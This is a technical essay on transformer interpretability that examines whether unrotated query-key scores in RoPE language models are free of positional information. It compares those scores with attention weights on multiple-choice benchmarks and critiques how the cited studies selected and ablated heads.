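Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the rotation where the model applies it. Their method, VPD, splits the weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, so that, apart from a remainder,

$$W_Q = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top, \qquad W_K = \sum_{c'} U'_{c'} V_{c'}'^{\top}$$

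Training favours pieces of which the model needs only a few on any input. The rest should be removable in any combination without changing the output, and the training process searches for the most damaging combinations to check this. Substituting the sums into the logit gives, apart from scaling,

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} \big(V_c^\top x_m\big)\,\big(U_c^\top R(n-m)\, U'_{c'}\big)\,\big(V_{c'}'^{\top} x_n\big)$$

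The outer brackets measure how active the two pieces are on these tokens. The middle bracket measures how strongly they interact at that distance, and unlike the parts in ACC++, it doesn't depend on where the text begins.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs. The largest query piece and the largest key piece are active on more than 96% of tokens, so they carry very little information about content. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative further back. Together they produce attention to the previous token and other recent ones, much as in the construction by Barbero and colleagues.

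Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, and removing other query pieces made no visible difference. This doesn't isolate the pair's effect, because the query piece also interacts with other keys. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore subtracted only the pair's contribution from the scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared on those prompts.

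The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words. In several heads, this interaction is strongest at longer distances and accounts for much of the attention to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. The distance at which a head attends most strongly therefore depends partly on the content of the key, as the rotation formula allows. In a more selective pair, the key piece responds to "it" and the query piece responds to a following verb such as "is" or "seems", which helps the model recognise phrases like "it is unusual".

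Each of the query and key pieces spans more than one head, so a researcher who examined one head at a time would see only part of each of these behaviours. It is unknown whether the method works as well on models thousands of times larger.

### What each method does with rotation

| Work | Parts of the score | Treatment of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Singular directions of weight matrices | No query or key composition scores for RoPE models |
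| Ahmad and colleagues | Singular directions, with biases | Tested on GPT-2 Small, which has none |
| Kamath and colleagues | Pairs of autoencoder features | Expansion derived without it |
| Lee and colleagues | Low-rank directions found by contrast | Absent from the formulas |
| Franco and colleagues | Component outputs along singular directions | Moved into the token vectors |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Pairs of weight pieces | Kept between query and key, at each distance |

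Only the last two expand the logit that a RoPE model feeds into softmax. Lee and colleagues studied two RoPE models but don't say whether they took queries and keys before or after the rotation. This matters most for their order feature. Boxes earlier in the list are also further from the question, so if the vectors were rotated, a contrast between first and fifth place could partly reflect distance. If they were unrotated, the order would have to be in the residual stream already.

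Kamath and colleagues note that RoPE adds positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain. They expect their approach to extend to it, but leave the effect of position on induction for future work. In the Aunt Sally prompt, one set of heads first has to record at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt". These heads' scores came mainly from a first name on the query side matching a title on the key side. But "Aunt" is the only title before the first "Sally", so content alone is enough to find it. With two aunts in the story, the heads would need position to choose the nearer title.

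## Whether leaving out the rotation removes position

Position can also reach a head through the residual stream. If earlier layers had recorded there where each "Aunt" stood, a head could find the nearer one by its unrotated score alone. So although the unrotated score leaves out RoPE's rotation by definition, only experiments can show that it is free of position. In their multiple-choice paper, Tulchinskii and colleagues say only that the score doesn't incorporate positional shifts. In their later logic paper, they make the stronger claim that it measures semantic alignment alone.

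Without the rotation, the score for the line break at position $t$ comes from applying the head's fixed matching rule to the residual stream vectors $x_N$ and $x_t$, so it depends on position only through those vectors. In the first layer of a RoPE model, the vectors are token embeddings and contain no position information. From the second layer on, they also contain the outputs of earlier heads, which can carry position information because those heads used rotated queries and keys under a causal mask.

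### Position from the causal mask

The mask would supply position even if no head used RoPE. In a model that begins each text with a special start token, a first-layer head might give equal weight to every token the mask allows. The start token would then make up $1/n$ of the head's mixture at position $n$. In the film question, its share would be about 0.030 at the line break after option A (token 33) and 0.014 at the one after option F (token 70). A head in the next layer whose keys respond to the start token's direction could then score A above F without any rotation.

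A start token isn't necessary to recover position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) describes an earlier proposal based on averaging. Later tokens average over more vectors, and an average of many unrelated vectors tends to be shorter, so its length roughly indicates position.

Their own proposal is that neighbouring tokens end up with similar vectors because they average over nearly the same tokens. Suppose the value vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and the head again weights them equally. The cosine similarity between its outputs at positions $k$ and $l$, with $k<l$, is

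$$\frac{1/l}{\sqrt{1/k}\,\sqrt{1/l}} = \sqrt{k/l}$$

This gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, but only 0.71 for positions 10 and 20.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on small six-layer models with no positional encoding. They measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens, which would happen about half the time by chance. In models with random weights, this happened 47–49% of the time for the token embeddings and 97–99% after the first layer. After training on puzzles such as adding or reversing numbers, it happened 80–95% of the time after the first layer. A comparison model without a causal mask didn't show the pattern, so the mask seems to produce it even before training. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither length nor similarity fully explains how their models solve tasks that depend on position.

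Dot products tend to be larger for similar vectors, at least when a model rescales them to the same length. An unrotated score could therefore favour nearby tokens if their vectors are similar. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove that the causal mask can make attention scores depend on position even in a model with no learned parameters, and find that the resulting scores tend to be higher for nearby pairs.

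Over many layers, the mask also increases the influence of early tokens. With three tokens and equal attention weights throughout, the first token supplies a third of the last token's mixture after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. The share grows because the last token receives information from the first both directly and through the second token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this share approaches 100% with depth under fairly general conditions. The proof is for a simplified network without a residual stream. In a real model, the residual stream would slow the effect by carrying each token's own vector forward.

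### Position inside a RoPE model

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, looked for positional information in versions of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They continued its training with different positional encodings, then averaged the internal vectors at each position over 32,000 texts. Averaging mostly cancels the content of individual texts and leaves what is common to each position. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages, but by the seventh layer, positions throughout the text had them.

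Dong and colleagues then subtracted these averages from the queries and keys. In the RoPE version, attention to the first tokens dropped sharply, and attention declined much less steeply with distance. RoPE was still part of the model, so some of the original decline must have come from positional information in the query and key vectors themselves. They show this for one head in the fifth layer and report similar results for many others.

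In heads whose queries and keys hardly vary, *TriAttention* (2026) uses only the average unrotated query and key to predict how attention changes with distance. The unrotated vectors therefore contain a distance preference, even though the unrotated score does not reflect it.

### Measuring the leak

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much attention logits depend on absolute position, meaning how far into the text a pair of tokens stands. RoPE alone makes a logit depend only on the distance between the tokens. For each head, they therefore fitted a baseline

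$$\ell_{m,n} = f(m-n) + \varepsilon$$

with a separate free value of $f$ for every distance. They then added the two positions $m$ and $n$ as further predictors. The leakage is the increase in the share of variation that the regression explains:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

Giving each distance its own value is a good choice because a straight line would fit RoPE's cosines badly and could make distance effects look like effects of absolute position. But the added predictors capture only linear trends, so the method could miss a more complicated dependence.

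Leakage was small on average but present in all the models. The table shows leakage as a percentage of the variation in the logits, averaged over heads, for the normal model and two altered versions.

| Model | Normal | Rotation switched off | Causal mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.43% | 4.13% | 0.51% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.53% | 4.96% | 0.14% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.82% | 3.91% | 0.22% |

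Some heads leaked much more than average, up to 24% in Mistral. Llama-3.2-1B leaked about as much on random tokens as on ordinary text, so the effect doesn't depend on the text's meaning. Leakage was highest for queries among the first five tokens, at 25–31%, and only about 1% for those between positions 50 and 100, which include the query in the film question.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute leakage to the mask if it disappears without the mask, and to the residual stream otherwise. The split depends heavily on how one averages. In Mistral, the residual stream's share is 12% in the table, 51% for queries among the first five tokens, and 66% if one calculates each layer's share and averages across layers.

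Their explanation of the mask's share of the leakage is also hard to reconcile with their definition of leakage. They point out that the softmax denominator adds up more terms later in the text, so an attention weight depends on the query's position even if the logits don't. But they define leakage on the logits, which a head computes before softmax. Removing the mask can change a logit only by changing what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The first layer has no earlier layers, so its logits can't change and all of its leakage should remain. Yet they report that only about half remained in Mistral. Their measurements may therefore include some effect of softmax.

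If the mask's effect arises only in the softmax denominator, it doesn't change the unrotated score. It also doesn't change any ranking of the options, because they all share one query and one denominator. If the effect reaches later logits through the residual stream, it can change the unrotated score too.

When Ruscio and colleagues switched off the rotation in every layer and head, leakage rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. They conclude that position in the residual stream becomes directly readable from the unrotated queries and keys. This is the closest anyone comes to measuring position in unrotated scores, but by layer 15 the residual stream had passed through fourteen layers working in a way the model had never been trained for. Tulchinskii and colleagues instead let the model run normally and leave out the rotation only when they calculate the score.

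The increase in leakage may also exaggerate the change. Leakage is a share of the total variation, and switching off the rotation removes much of the variation that comes from distance, so the same amount of absolute position would make up a larger share of what is left.

For multiple-choice questions, the measure may miss the most important effect. The query stays in one place, so an option that moves five tokens later also moves five tokens closer to it. If unrotated scores generally favoured nearby options, that preference would be part of the baseline as an effect of distance and wouldn't count as leakage. A better test would run the model normally, save the queries and keys before rotation, and check whether the same option scores differently in different positions.

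Correcting the score by removing position from the residual stream looks difficult. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the direction that best predicted a token's position reduced leakage by only 3%. Removing the 52 heads that attended most to the attention sink reduced leakage by 8%, less than the 17% from removing 52 random heads. Information about position seems to be spread over many directions and heads.

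### Why every first-layer head picks option A

Tulchinskii and colleagues report what looks like an extreme positional bias in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In all 28 heads of the first layer, the unrotated score is highest for option A, whatever the right answer is. They describe the early layers as "a pure positional prior".

For the first layer, a simpler explanation is that the options tie. The prompt template ends every option with a full stop and a line break, so the tokens being compared should be identical. In the first layer of a RoPE model, identical tokens have identical embeddings and therefore identical unrotated keys. In each head, all six options should then get the same score. When several options tie for the highest score, software usually returns the first, which here would be A.

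This is an inference, since Tulchinskii and colleagues don't report the scores. It would be easy to check by printing them, or by listing the options in reverse order in the code, which should make every head select F. A real preference for A would require the first-layer keys to differ by position, which they can't do before rotation.

Gelberg and colleagues prove that a RoPE head generally attends unevenly even when every token in the text is the same, so the rotated logits need not be equal. If the inference is right, the unrotated score is free of position only in the first layer, where it is useless for choosing an answer. The explanation doesn't cover the next few layers, where the line breaks already have different vectors.

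### Option bias in later layers

In the same model, the number of heads that favour option F rises from about the fifth layer, peaks at 25 of 28 shortly before the halfway point, and falls almost to zero by about 70% of the way through. Tulchinskii and colleagues call this an "uncertainty sink", because they describe F as "I don't know".

F is also always the last option, because the two filler options stay in place when the others are shuffled. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the model prefers admitting uncertainty or prefers the end of the list. The wording is inconsistent too, since in the example prompts F is "None of the above" and E is "I don't know". Putting the fillers first in some prompts would help separate the two explanations.

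Another result also suggests a preference for the end of the list. When Tulchinskii and colleagues used only the four real options, some heads chose the same option for every question, usually the last. These choices also came from unrotated scores, so leaving out the rotation evidently doesn't stop a head from favouring a particular place. The cause might instead be the letter, because the vector at the line break can include information about the "D" at the start of the line. In either case, the score is measuring something other than the option's meaning.

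The heads that answer well are less biased, but still biased. Tulchinskii and colleagues measured how often the three best heads chose each option on MMLU. The heads sometimes favored much the same options as the model's output, but often favored different ones. With five solved examples in the prompt, their choices came closer to the distribution of correct answers.

Permutation accuracy gives a rough comparison between the unrotated score and attention weights. If the rotation were the main source of positional bias, correct answers from the unrotated score should stay correct after the options are shuffled much more often than those from attention weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct, calculated from the zero-shot results for Llama-3.1-8B.

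| | Unrotated score | Attention weight | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| CosmosQA | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 81% | 57% |
| HaluDialogue | 75% | 79% | 72% |

Leaving out the rotation makes little difference to how stable the answers are under shuffling. The unrotated score is slightly more stable on three benchmarks and less stable on the fourth. Most of its stability on HellaSwag comes from using a head instead of the model's output, and the attention weight has nearly the same advantage. The unrotated score can be much less stable in other models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, only half of its correct answers on HellaSwag stayed correct after shuffling.

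Not all of these changes are due to position. The line break after option C comes after A and B, so its vector can include information about the text of those options, which shuffling changes. Tulchinskii and colleagues also chose the best head again after shuffling, so the answers before and after shuffling sometimes come from different heads.

### Models with absolute embeddings

GPT-2 and similar models have no rotation to leave out. If $e$ is a token's embedding and $p$ its position vector, a first-layer head's query-key product expands (ignoring rescaling and biases) to

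$$(e_m + p_m)^\top M\,(e_n + p_n) = e_m^\top M e_n + e_m^\top M p_n + p_m^\top M e_n + p_m^\top M p_n$$

where $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. Only the first of the four terms on the right is free of position. The plain dot product is the attention logit apart from scaling, and it contains all four.

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 512 sequences through each of eight models twice, once with positions numbered from 0 and once with every position number increased by 16, 64 or 256. The tokens and the distances between them stayed the same. They recorded the largest change in any first-layer logit as a fraction of the largest logit.

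| | Absolute embeddings (GPT-2, GPT-Neo) | RoPE (Pythia, SmolLM2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest first-layer change | 0.42–1.19 | Rounding error only |
| Most likely next token changed | 14–87% of positions | At most 0.04% |

With absolute embeddings, the logits changed by about their own magnitude. A dot product from GPT-2 is therefore a poor example of a score without position, even though GPT-2 uses no rotation. In a larger test on 33 models, a shift of 256 positions lowered the accuracy of the models with absolute embeddings by 13 to 52 percentage points. In the RoPE and ALiBi models, only 40 of 948,000 answers changed at full numerical precision.

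Zhang and colleagues changed only the numbering. Each token still had the same number of tokens before it, so the causal mask provided the same information about its place. Their result therefore doesn't show that RoPE models lack information about absolute position, and it doesn't contradict the leakage results. The unrotated score in a RoPE model should pass this test too, because none of the internal vectors change, but it could still depend on how far a token is from the start of the text. When Zhang and colleagues instead left a gap in the numbering partway through the prompt, which changes some distances, the answers changed with all three encodings.

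### When the unrotated score is part of the logit

Some newer designs rotate only part of each query and key. In *Grouped Value Attention*, Tripathi, Kumar and Khan (2026) use a method called decoupled RoPE, which they take from DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. Each query and key has a content part that is never rotated and a smaller positional part that is. Apart from scaling, the logit is

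$$\ell_{m,n} \propto \big(q_m^{\text{content}}\big)^\top k_n^{\text{content}} + \big(q_m^{\text{pos}}\big)^\top R(n-m)\,k_n^{\text{pos}}$$

The models split each key into a content part and a positional part to save memory. They rebuild the content part from stored values, and a rotation between query and key would prevent an important shortcut in that calculation. The positional part has only 16 or 24 dimensions in these models, which have about 350 million parameters.

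This design gives the unrotated score a much firmer basis, because the model adds the content term into its logit. Researchers would have to use the content term alone, because including the positional part without its rotation would add a number that the model never uses. The content term can still be misleading. If it is 5 for one token and 4 for another, and the rotated term is −1 and 1 respectively, the second token gets more attention despite its lower content term. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that Tulchinskii and colleagues tested have the architecture of the Qwen models they are based on, so the results don't cover this design.

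The name "content" is also misleading. Both parts come from the residual stream, so after the first layer the content part can include any positional information that earlier layers added to it.

In a layer with no positional encoding, the unrotated score equals the logit apart from scaling. Dong and colleagues trained one version of TinyLlama with no positional encoding in any layer. Its attention still declined with distance and favoured the first tokens. When they subtracted the position averages from its queries and keys, the decline disappeared and attention to the first tokens fell sharply. The unrotated score is therefore correct for these heads, but it still partly reflects position.

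## Whether unrotated scores predict better than attention weights

An unrotated score can predict answers better than an attention weight even if it contains some positional information. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested both measures on the same multiple-choice benchmarks, and the results were close. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unrotated score was on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the attention weight with no solved examples in the prompt, and 0.2 points less accurate with five.

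### What the comparison isolates

For one head and one prompt, the query is at the final colon (position $N$), and each option has a key at the line break $t_i$ that follows it. The options' attention weights come from the same softmax, which preserves order, so the option with the largest weight also has the largest $q_N^\top R(t_i-N)\,k_{t_i}$. Replacing $R$ with the identity matrix, as *BELT* (2026) does to describe attention with RoPE disabled, ranks the options by unrotated score.

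An attention sink that takes 95% of the weight shrinks every option's weight by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking. Unrotated scores and attention weights also use queries and keys from the same normal run of the model. Within one head, only RoPE's rotation can make the two measures rank different options first, unless the software rounds several tiny weights to the same number.

This argument doesn't cover the true-or-false logic task, where each answer has its own query and therefore its own softmax. The attention logit would be the right comparison there. In the logic paper, Tulchinskii and colleagues contrast their score with raw attention weights but compare its accuracy only with that of the model's output.

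In the published multiple-choice comparison, Tulchinskii and colleagues choose the best head separately for each measure, so the two accuracies can come from different heads. Suppose head X is 62% accurate with unrotated scores but only 50% with attention weights, while head Y is 61% accurate with both. The comparison would show 62% against 61%, even though the rotation lowers head X's accuracy by twelve points. A small gap therefore shows that some head does well with attention weights, but not that the rotation is harmless in every head.

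### The results

The first table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Zero-shot: attention weight | Zero-shot: unrotated score | Five-shot: attention weight | Five-shot: unrotated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| CosmosQA | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| HaluDialogue | 56.6 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 67.0 |

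The gap between the two measures is larger than one point only on zero-shot HellaSwag. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret because the paper's two sets of zero-shot figures for the unrotated score in this model themselves differ by 0.9 points on MMLU and 0.6 on HellaSwag.

Llama-2-7B has larger gaps, but they go in both directions. Each cell gives the attention weight's accuracy first and the unrotated score's second.

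| Solved examples | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 / 33.6 | 40.6 / 41.4 | 34.8 / 33.0 | 31.4 / 37.1 |
| 1 | 39.9 / 40.7 | 48.5 / 50.0 | 40.0 / 37.1 | 39.9 / 36.6 |
| 2 | 39.8 / 42.1 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 41.7 / 40.4 | 39.3 / 40.6 |
| 3 | 40.5 / 40.5 | 61.8 / 59.3 | 42.6 / 42.7 | 41.1 / 42.3 |
| 4 | 41.0 / 42.0 | 62.3 / 61.5 | 43.2 / 45.7 | 42.1 / 45.3 |
| 5 | 42.1 / 42.7 | 62.3 / 61.0 | 43.5 / 42.3 | 39.9 / 42.8 |

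The unrotated score predicts better than the attention weight in 14 of the 24 settings, worse in nine and equally well in one. Its average lead is about a third of a point, but without HaluDialogue it would be behind on average. On permutation accuracy, which requires the right answer both before and after the options are shuffled, the attention weight is ahead by about 0.2 points on average. This result is rather disappointing, because the unrotated score does not depend on distance and so should have its clearest advantage on this measure.

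### Does the method need the rotation removed?

Tulchinskii and colleagues say in their abstract that the properties of select-and-copy heads critically require removing RoPE. If those properties include answering benchmark questions accurately, their results contradict this claim. Answers read from a chosen head's ordinary attention weights are nearly as accurate as those read from unrotated scores in most settings, and more accurate in some.

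The claim might still hold for other properties, such as ignoring the symbols that label the options or handling long lists of options. But Tulchinskii and colleagues report only unrotated scores in those experiments, with no attention weights for comparison.

Other parts of the paper also suggest that attention weights are good enough. In the film question, head 24 in layer 14 of Llama-2-7B attended mainly to the line breaks after the options, and its attention was highest for Madonna, the right answer. The first version of the paper also used attention weights to define HeadScore, the method for finding heads without labels, and did not mention removing the rotation. HeadScore still ranked the most reliable Llama-2-7B heads highly. In that version, Tulchinskii and colleagues also used attention weights to pick the heads they removed when testing whether the model depended on them. In a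 later version, they used unrotated scores to pick the heads to remove from two newer models.

They say the unrotated scores give a clearer picture than the attention weights in the film question. Part of that clarity may come from scaling. Their plot shows the scores after softmax, and they define the score without dividing by $\sqrt d$, which is about 11.3 in this model. If they put the undivided scores into softmax, a 10-point lead in score would give one option about 22,000 times the share of another. With the usual division, the same lead would give it about 2.4 times the share.

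### How much comes from the head and how much from the rotation

The improvement over the model's own output comes from reading a well-chosen head and then leaving out the rotation. The attention-weight results separate the effects of these two steps. The table gives the zero-shot gains in percentage points.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: chosen head | Llama-3.1-8B: no rotation | Llama-2-7B: chosen head | Llama-2-7B: no rotation |
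|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.7 | +0.7 | +8.1 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA | +3.6 | −0.2 | +9.5 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | +20.7 | +3.9 | +8.3 | −1.8 |
| HaluDialogue | +5.4 | +0.4 | +10.3 | +5.7 |

On average, using the chosen head adds 8.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1 in Llama-2-7B, and leaving out the rotation adds another 1.2 and 0.9. Roughly nine tenths of the total gain comes from the head. The gain from the head also includes the benefit of avoiding option letters and of using 500 labelled questions to find the head.

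Attention weights from selected heads are also useful in document search. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads that attend to relevant documents and not to irrelevant ones, then ranks documents by the attention these heads give them. The resulting reranker was state-of-the-art, and the best heads were in the middle layers, as they are for multiple-choice questions. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also treats attention from a few selected heads as a reliable sign of which sentences are relevant. Both methods work without unrotated scores, but the papers don't rule out that unrotated scores would work better.

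### Why the two measures usually agree

The most likely reason is that the accurate heads rely on slowly rotating coordinate pairs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) makes this argument for retrieval heads, which find and copy information from far back in a text.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested this by hiding a random passphrase in a long stretch of book text and asking the model for it. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested but varied in size. Retrieval heads do a similar job to select-and-copy heads, though they may not be the same heads.

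RoPE rotates 34 of the 64 coordinate pairs in a Llama-2-7B head by less than half a radian over the 37 tokens between the first and last options in the film question. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a larger RoPE base, 43 of the 64 pairs rotate by less than half a radian over the same distance.

Slow pairs don't guarantee agreement, however. Write each key as the head's average key $\bar k$ plus a deviation $\delta_i$ that is particular to the option. The unrotated scores of options $i$ and $j$ then differ by

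$$q^\top(\delta_i-\delta_j)$$

because the average key cancels. With the rotation, writing $R_i$ for $R(t_i-N)$, the difference becomes

$$q^\top(R_i-R_j)\,\bar k \;+\; q^\top(R_i\delta_i-R_j\delta_j)$$

The first term favours some places in the list regardless of what the options mean. Suppose the average key contributes 100 to the score through a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token. At a distance of two tokens it still contributes almost 100, but at 39 tokens only 92.5. The nearer option therefore scores about 7.5 higher, which could easily outweigh a real difference in meaning.

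This could matter in many heads, because *TriAttention* reports that unrotated queries and keys cluster tightly around a fixed, non-zero centre in the vast majority of heads in Qwen3-8B. Tulchinskii and colleagues pick the most accurate head for each measure, so they probably avoid the heads where the first term reduces accuracy most.

### The larger zero-shot gaps

The unrotated score's two largest leads both occur in the zero-shot setting, 5.7 points on HaluDialogue with Llama-2-7B and 3.9 points on HellaSwag with Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has established why.

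Long options may be the cause. The options in these two benchmarks are often whole sentences, so the first one ends much further from "Answer:" than the last. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives an expected attention score that falls roughly with the logarithm of token distance, assuming that the query and key match equally well before rotation. That would put early options at a disadvantage. But Barbero and colleagues showed that such a decline depends on how queries and keys line up. Also, on HellaSwag, the unrotated score was the less accurate measure in Llama-2-7B.

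A more serious difficulty is that distance alone can't explain why the gap closes when the prompt includes solved examples. The examples come before the question, so every option stays the same distance from the final colon and RoPE applies the same rotations. Yet in Llama-2-7B a single example turns the 5.7-point lead on HaluDialogue into a 3.3-point deficit, and in Llama-3.1-8B the HellaSwag lead disappears with five examples.

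Perhaps the examples indicate what kind of answer is needed, which changes the query so that it matches the right option strongly enough to outweigh the distance term.

Alternatively, the gaps may partly reflect luck in choosing heads. With 500 calibration questions, a head's measured accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so two heads with the same measured accuracy can easily differ by several points on the test questions. Heads are chosen again for each measure and each number of examples, which would also explain why the sign of the gap keeps changing. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the first.

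### Longer distances

Multiple-choice prompts are short, and rotation might do more harm over thousands of tokens. In *ReAttention*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) use unrotated products to help models handle longer inputs than they normally can. Their method keeps the first 32 and last 4,096 tokens, adds the stretches in between that contain the highest-scoring tokens, and then applies ordinary attention, with rotation, to all the selected tokens. They argue that scores without positional encoding are better at locating key information.

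With this method, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.6 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, compared with 38.8 for ordinary attention. On multiple-choice questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, the instruction-tuned version rose from 21.8% to 40.6%. Most of that gain apparently came from giving the model less text to process rather than from using unrotated scores, since StreamingLLM, which keeps only the beginning and end of the text, reached 35.8%.

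The remaining five points or so suggest that the selection finds something useful. The experiment doesn't test selection by rotated scores, so it doesn't show whether that would have found less. Unrotated scores have a practical advantage beyond the model's training length, where rotated scores would involve distances that didn't occur in training.

### A fairer test

In a better experiment, researchers would run each prompt once, save the queries and keys before rotation, and calculate both measures for every head. They could then report four accuracies, one for each combination of the measure used to choose the head and the measure used to read it. In the earlier example, this would show that head X loses twelve points of accuracy because of the rotation. Repeating the choice of head with many sets of calibration questions would show how much of any gap is luck.

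The distances need to vary too. Moving each option through every place in the list would help, as would adding neutral text between the options, but both also change the vectors in later layers. A cleaner method is to keep the saved vectors and change only the angle, using

$$q_N^\top R\big(\lambda(t_i-N)\big)\,k_{t_i}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 this is the unrotated score, and at 1 it ranks the options as the attention weight does. If distance really interferes with the choice, accuracy should generally fall as $\lambda$ rises, and fall most for widely spaced options.

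A useful control would give all the options the same distance, say 20 tokens. The unrotated score also gives them equal distances, but it sets that distance to zero, where the options never occur. If a shared distance of 20 predicted better than either the unrotated score or the attention weight, the benefit would come from treating the options alike, not from removing the rotation.

The published accuracies are also not enough to judge significance, because both measures answer the same questions. McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one measure gets right. If the unrotated score alone is right on $b$ questions and the attention weight alone on $c$, the statistic is

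$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The 0.7-point lead on MMLU in Llama-3.1-8B amounts to about 66 of the 9,500 test questions. If $b+c$ were 500, the statistic would be 8.7, which is clearly significant, but if it were 2,000 it would be only 2.2. Tulchinskii and colleagues ran this test between the unrotated score and the model's output for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where a lead of 0.65 points on HellaSwag just missed significance ($p = 0.056$). They didn't run it between the unrotated score and the attention weight.

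Bayram's study is a good example for the rest of the design. It gives every model the same texts, although their tokenizers split them differently, and it accounts for the dependence between heads in the same layer. It also shows that testing one family of models isn't enough, because a result can reverse in another. Bayram compared how strongly retrieval heads and other heads use their query dimensions, and found significant differences in opposite directions in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but no significant difference in two Llama models.

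## Whether a readable score is one the model uses

A better test of accuracy would still leave open whether the model uses the score. A speedometer shows how fast a car is going, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the speed. People easily run together three claims about select-and-copy heads, and each needs its own evidence:

- A researcher can read the answer from a head. This needs accurate predictions on questions that played no part in choosing the head.
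- The head matters to the model's answer. This needs an intervention: changing the head has to change the answers more than a similar change to other heads does.
- The unrotated score is how the head matters. This needs an experiment in which the unrotated score and the attention logit predict different results.

Tulchinskii and colleagues have good evidence that some heads are readable and mixed evidence that those heads matter. Their experiments don't separate the unrotated score from the logit.

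### Choosing the best of many heads

Held-out questions are a very good check on whether a head scored well by chance. If all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B guessed independently among the four real options, each would be right about 25% of the time on average, but the luckiest would reach about 31% on the 500 calibration questions. On the 9,500 test questions, that head would drop back to 25%, give or take half a percentage point.

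Choosing the best layer on the test data instead of separate validation data can greatly inflate that layer's score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this effect in models of brain recordings and reports an increase of 0.034 on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse.

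A head that works on held-out questions from the same benchmark may not work under other conditions, though. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose a head using plain prompts, then tested it with prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to imitate an emotion or a character. The head's accuracy on HellaSwag was 47.8%, compared with 62.2% when they reselected the head for each prompt. On MMLU, keeping the original head didn't lower accuracy.

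Even a head that passes all these tests may have no effect on the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, shows that information doesn't have to be readable to affect a prediction, and that being readable isn't enough. A probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could read the count from the object tokens in the final layer, but replacing those vectors did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors did flip predictions, although probes recovered little about the count.

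### Removing the heads

To test the heads' influence, Tulchinskii and colleagues zeroed every head whose unrotated scores identified correct answers more often than chance. They compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same number of heads. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the selected heads brought accuracy close to random guessing, a far larger drop than the random sets caused.

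The results are weaker for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix G that accuracy still fell substantially, but in some cases no more than after removing random heads. Their abstract mentions only the collapse in accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuning brought other heads into the decision.

The control may be part of the problem, because "better than chance" is a lenient cut-off. If 300 of 1,024 heads passed it, a random draw of 300 from the whole model would include about 88 of those heads and also disrupt a lot of unrelated processing. The selected heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads can come from any layer.

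Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a stricter control that compares each selected head with another from the same layer. Huang chose five heads in GPT-2 Small using half of a set of word-copying examples. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, while removing a matched head lowered it by 0.051. But the selected heads may not have been specific to copying. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic, but this difference wasn't clearly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$), and a larger repeat of the test gave $p = 0.274$.

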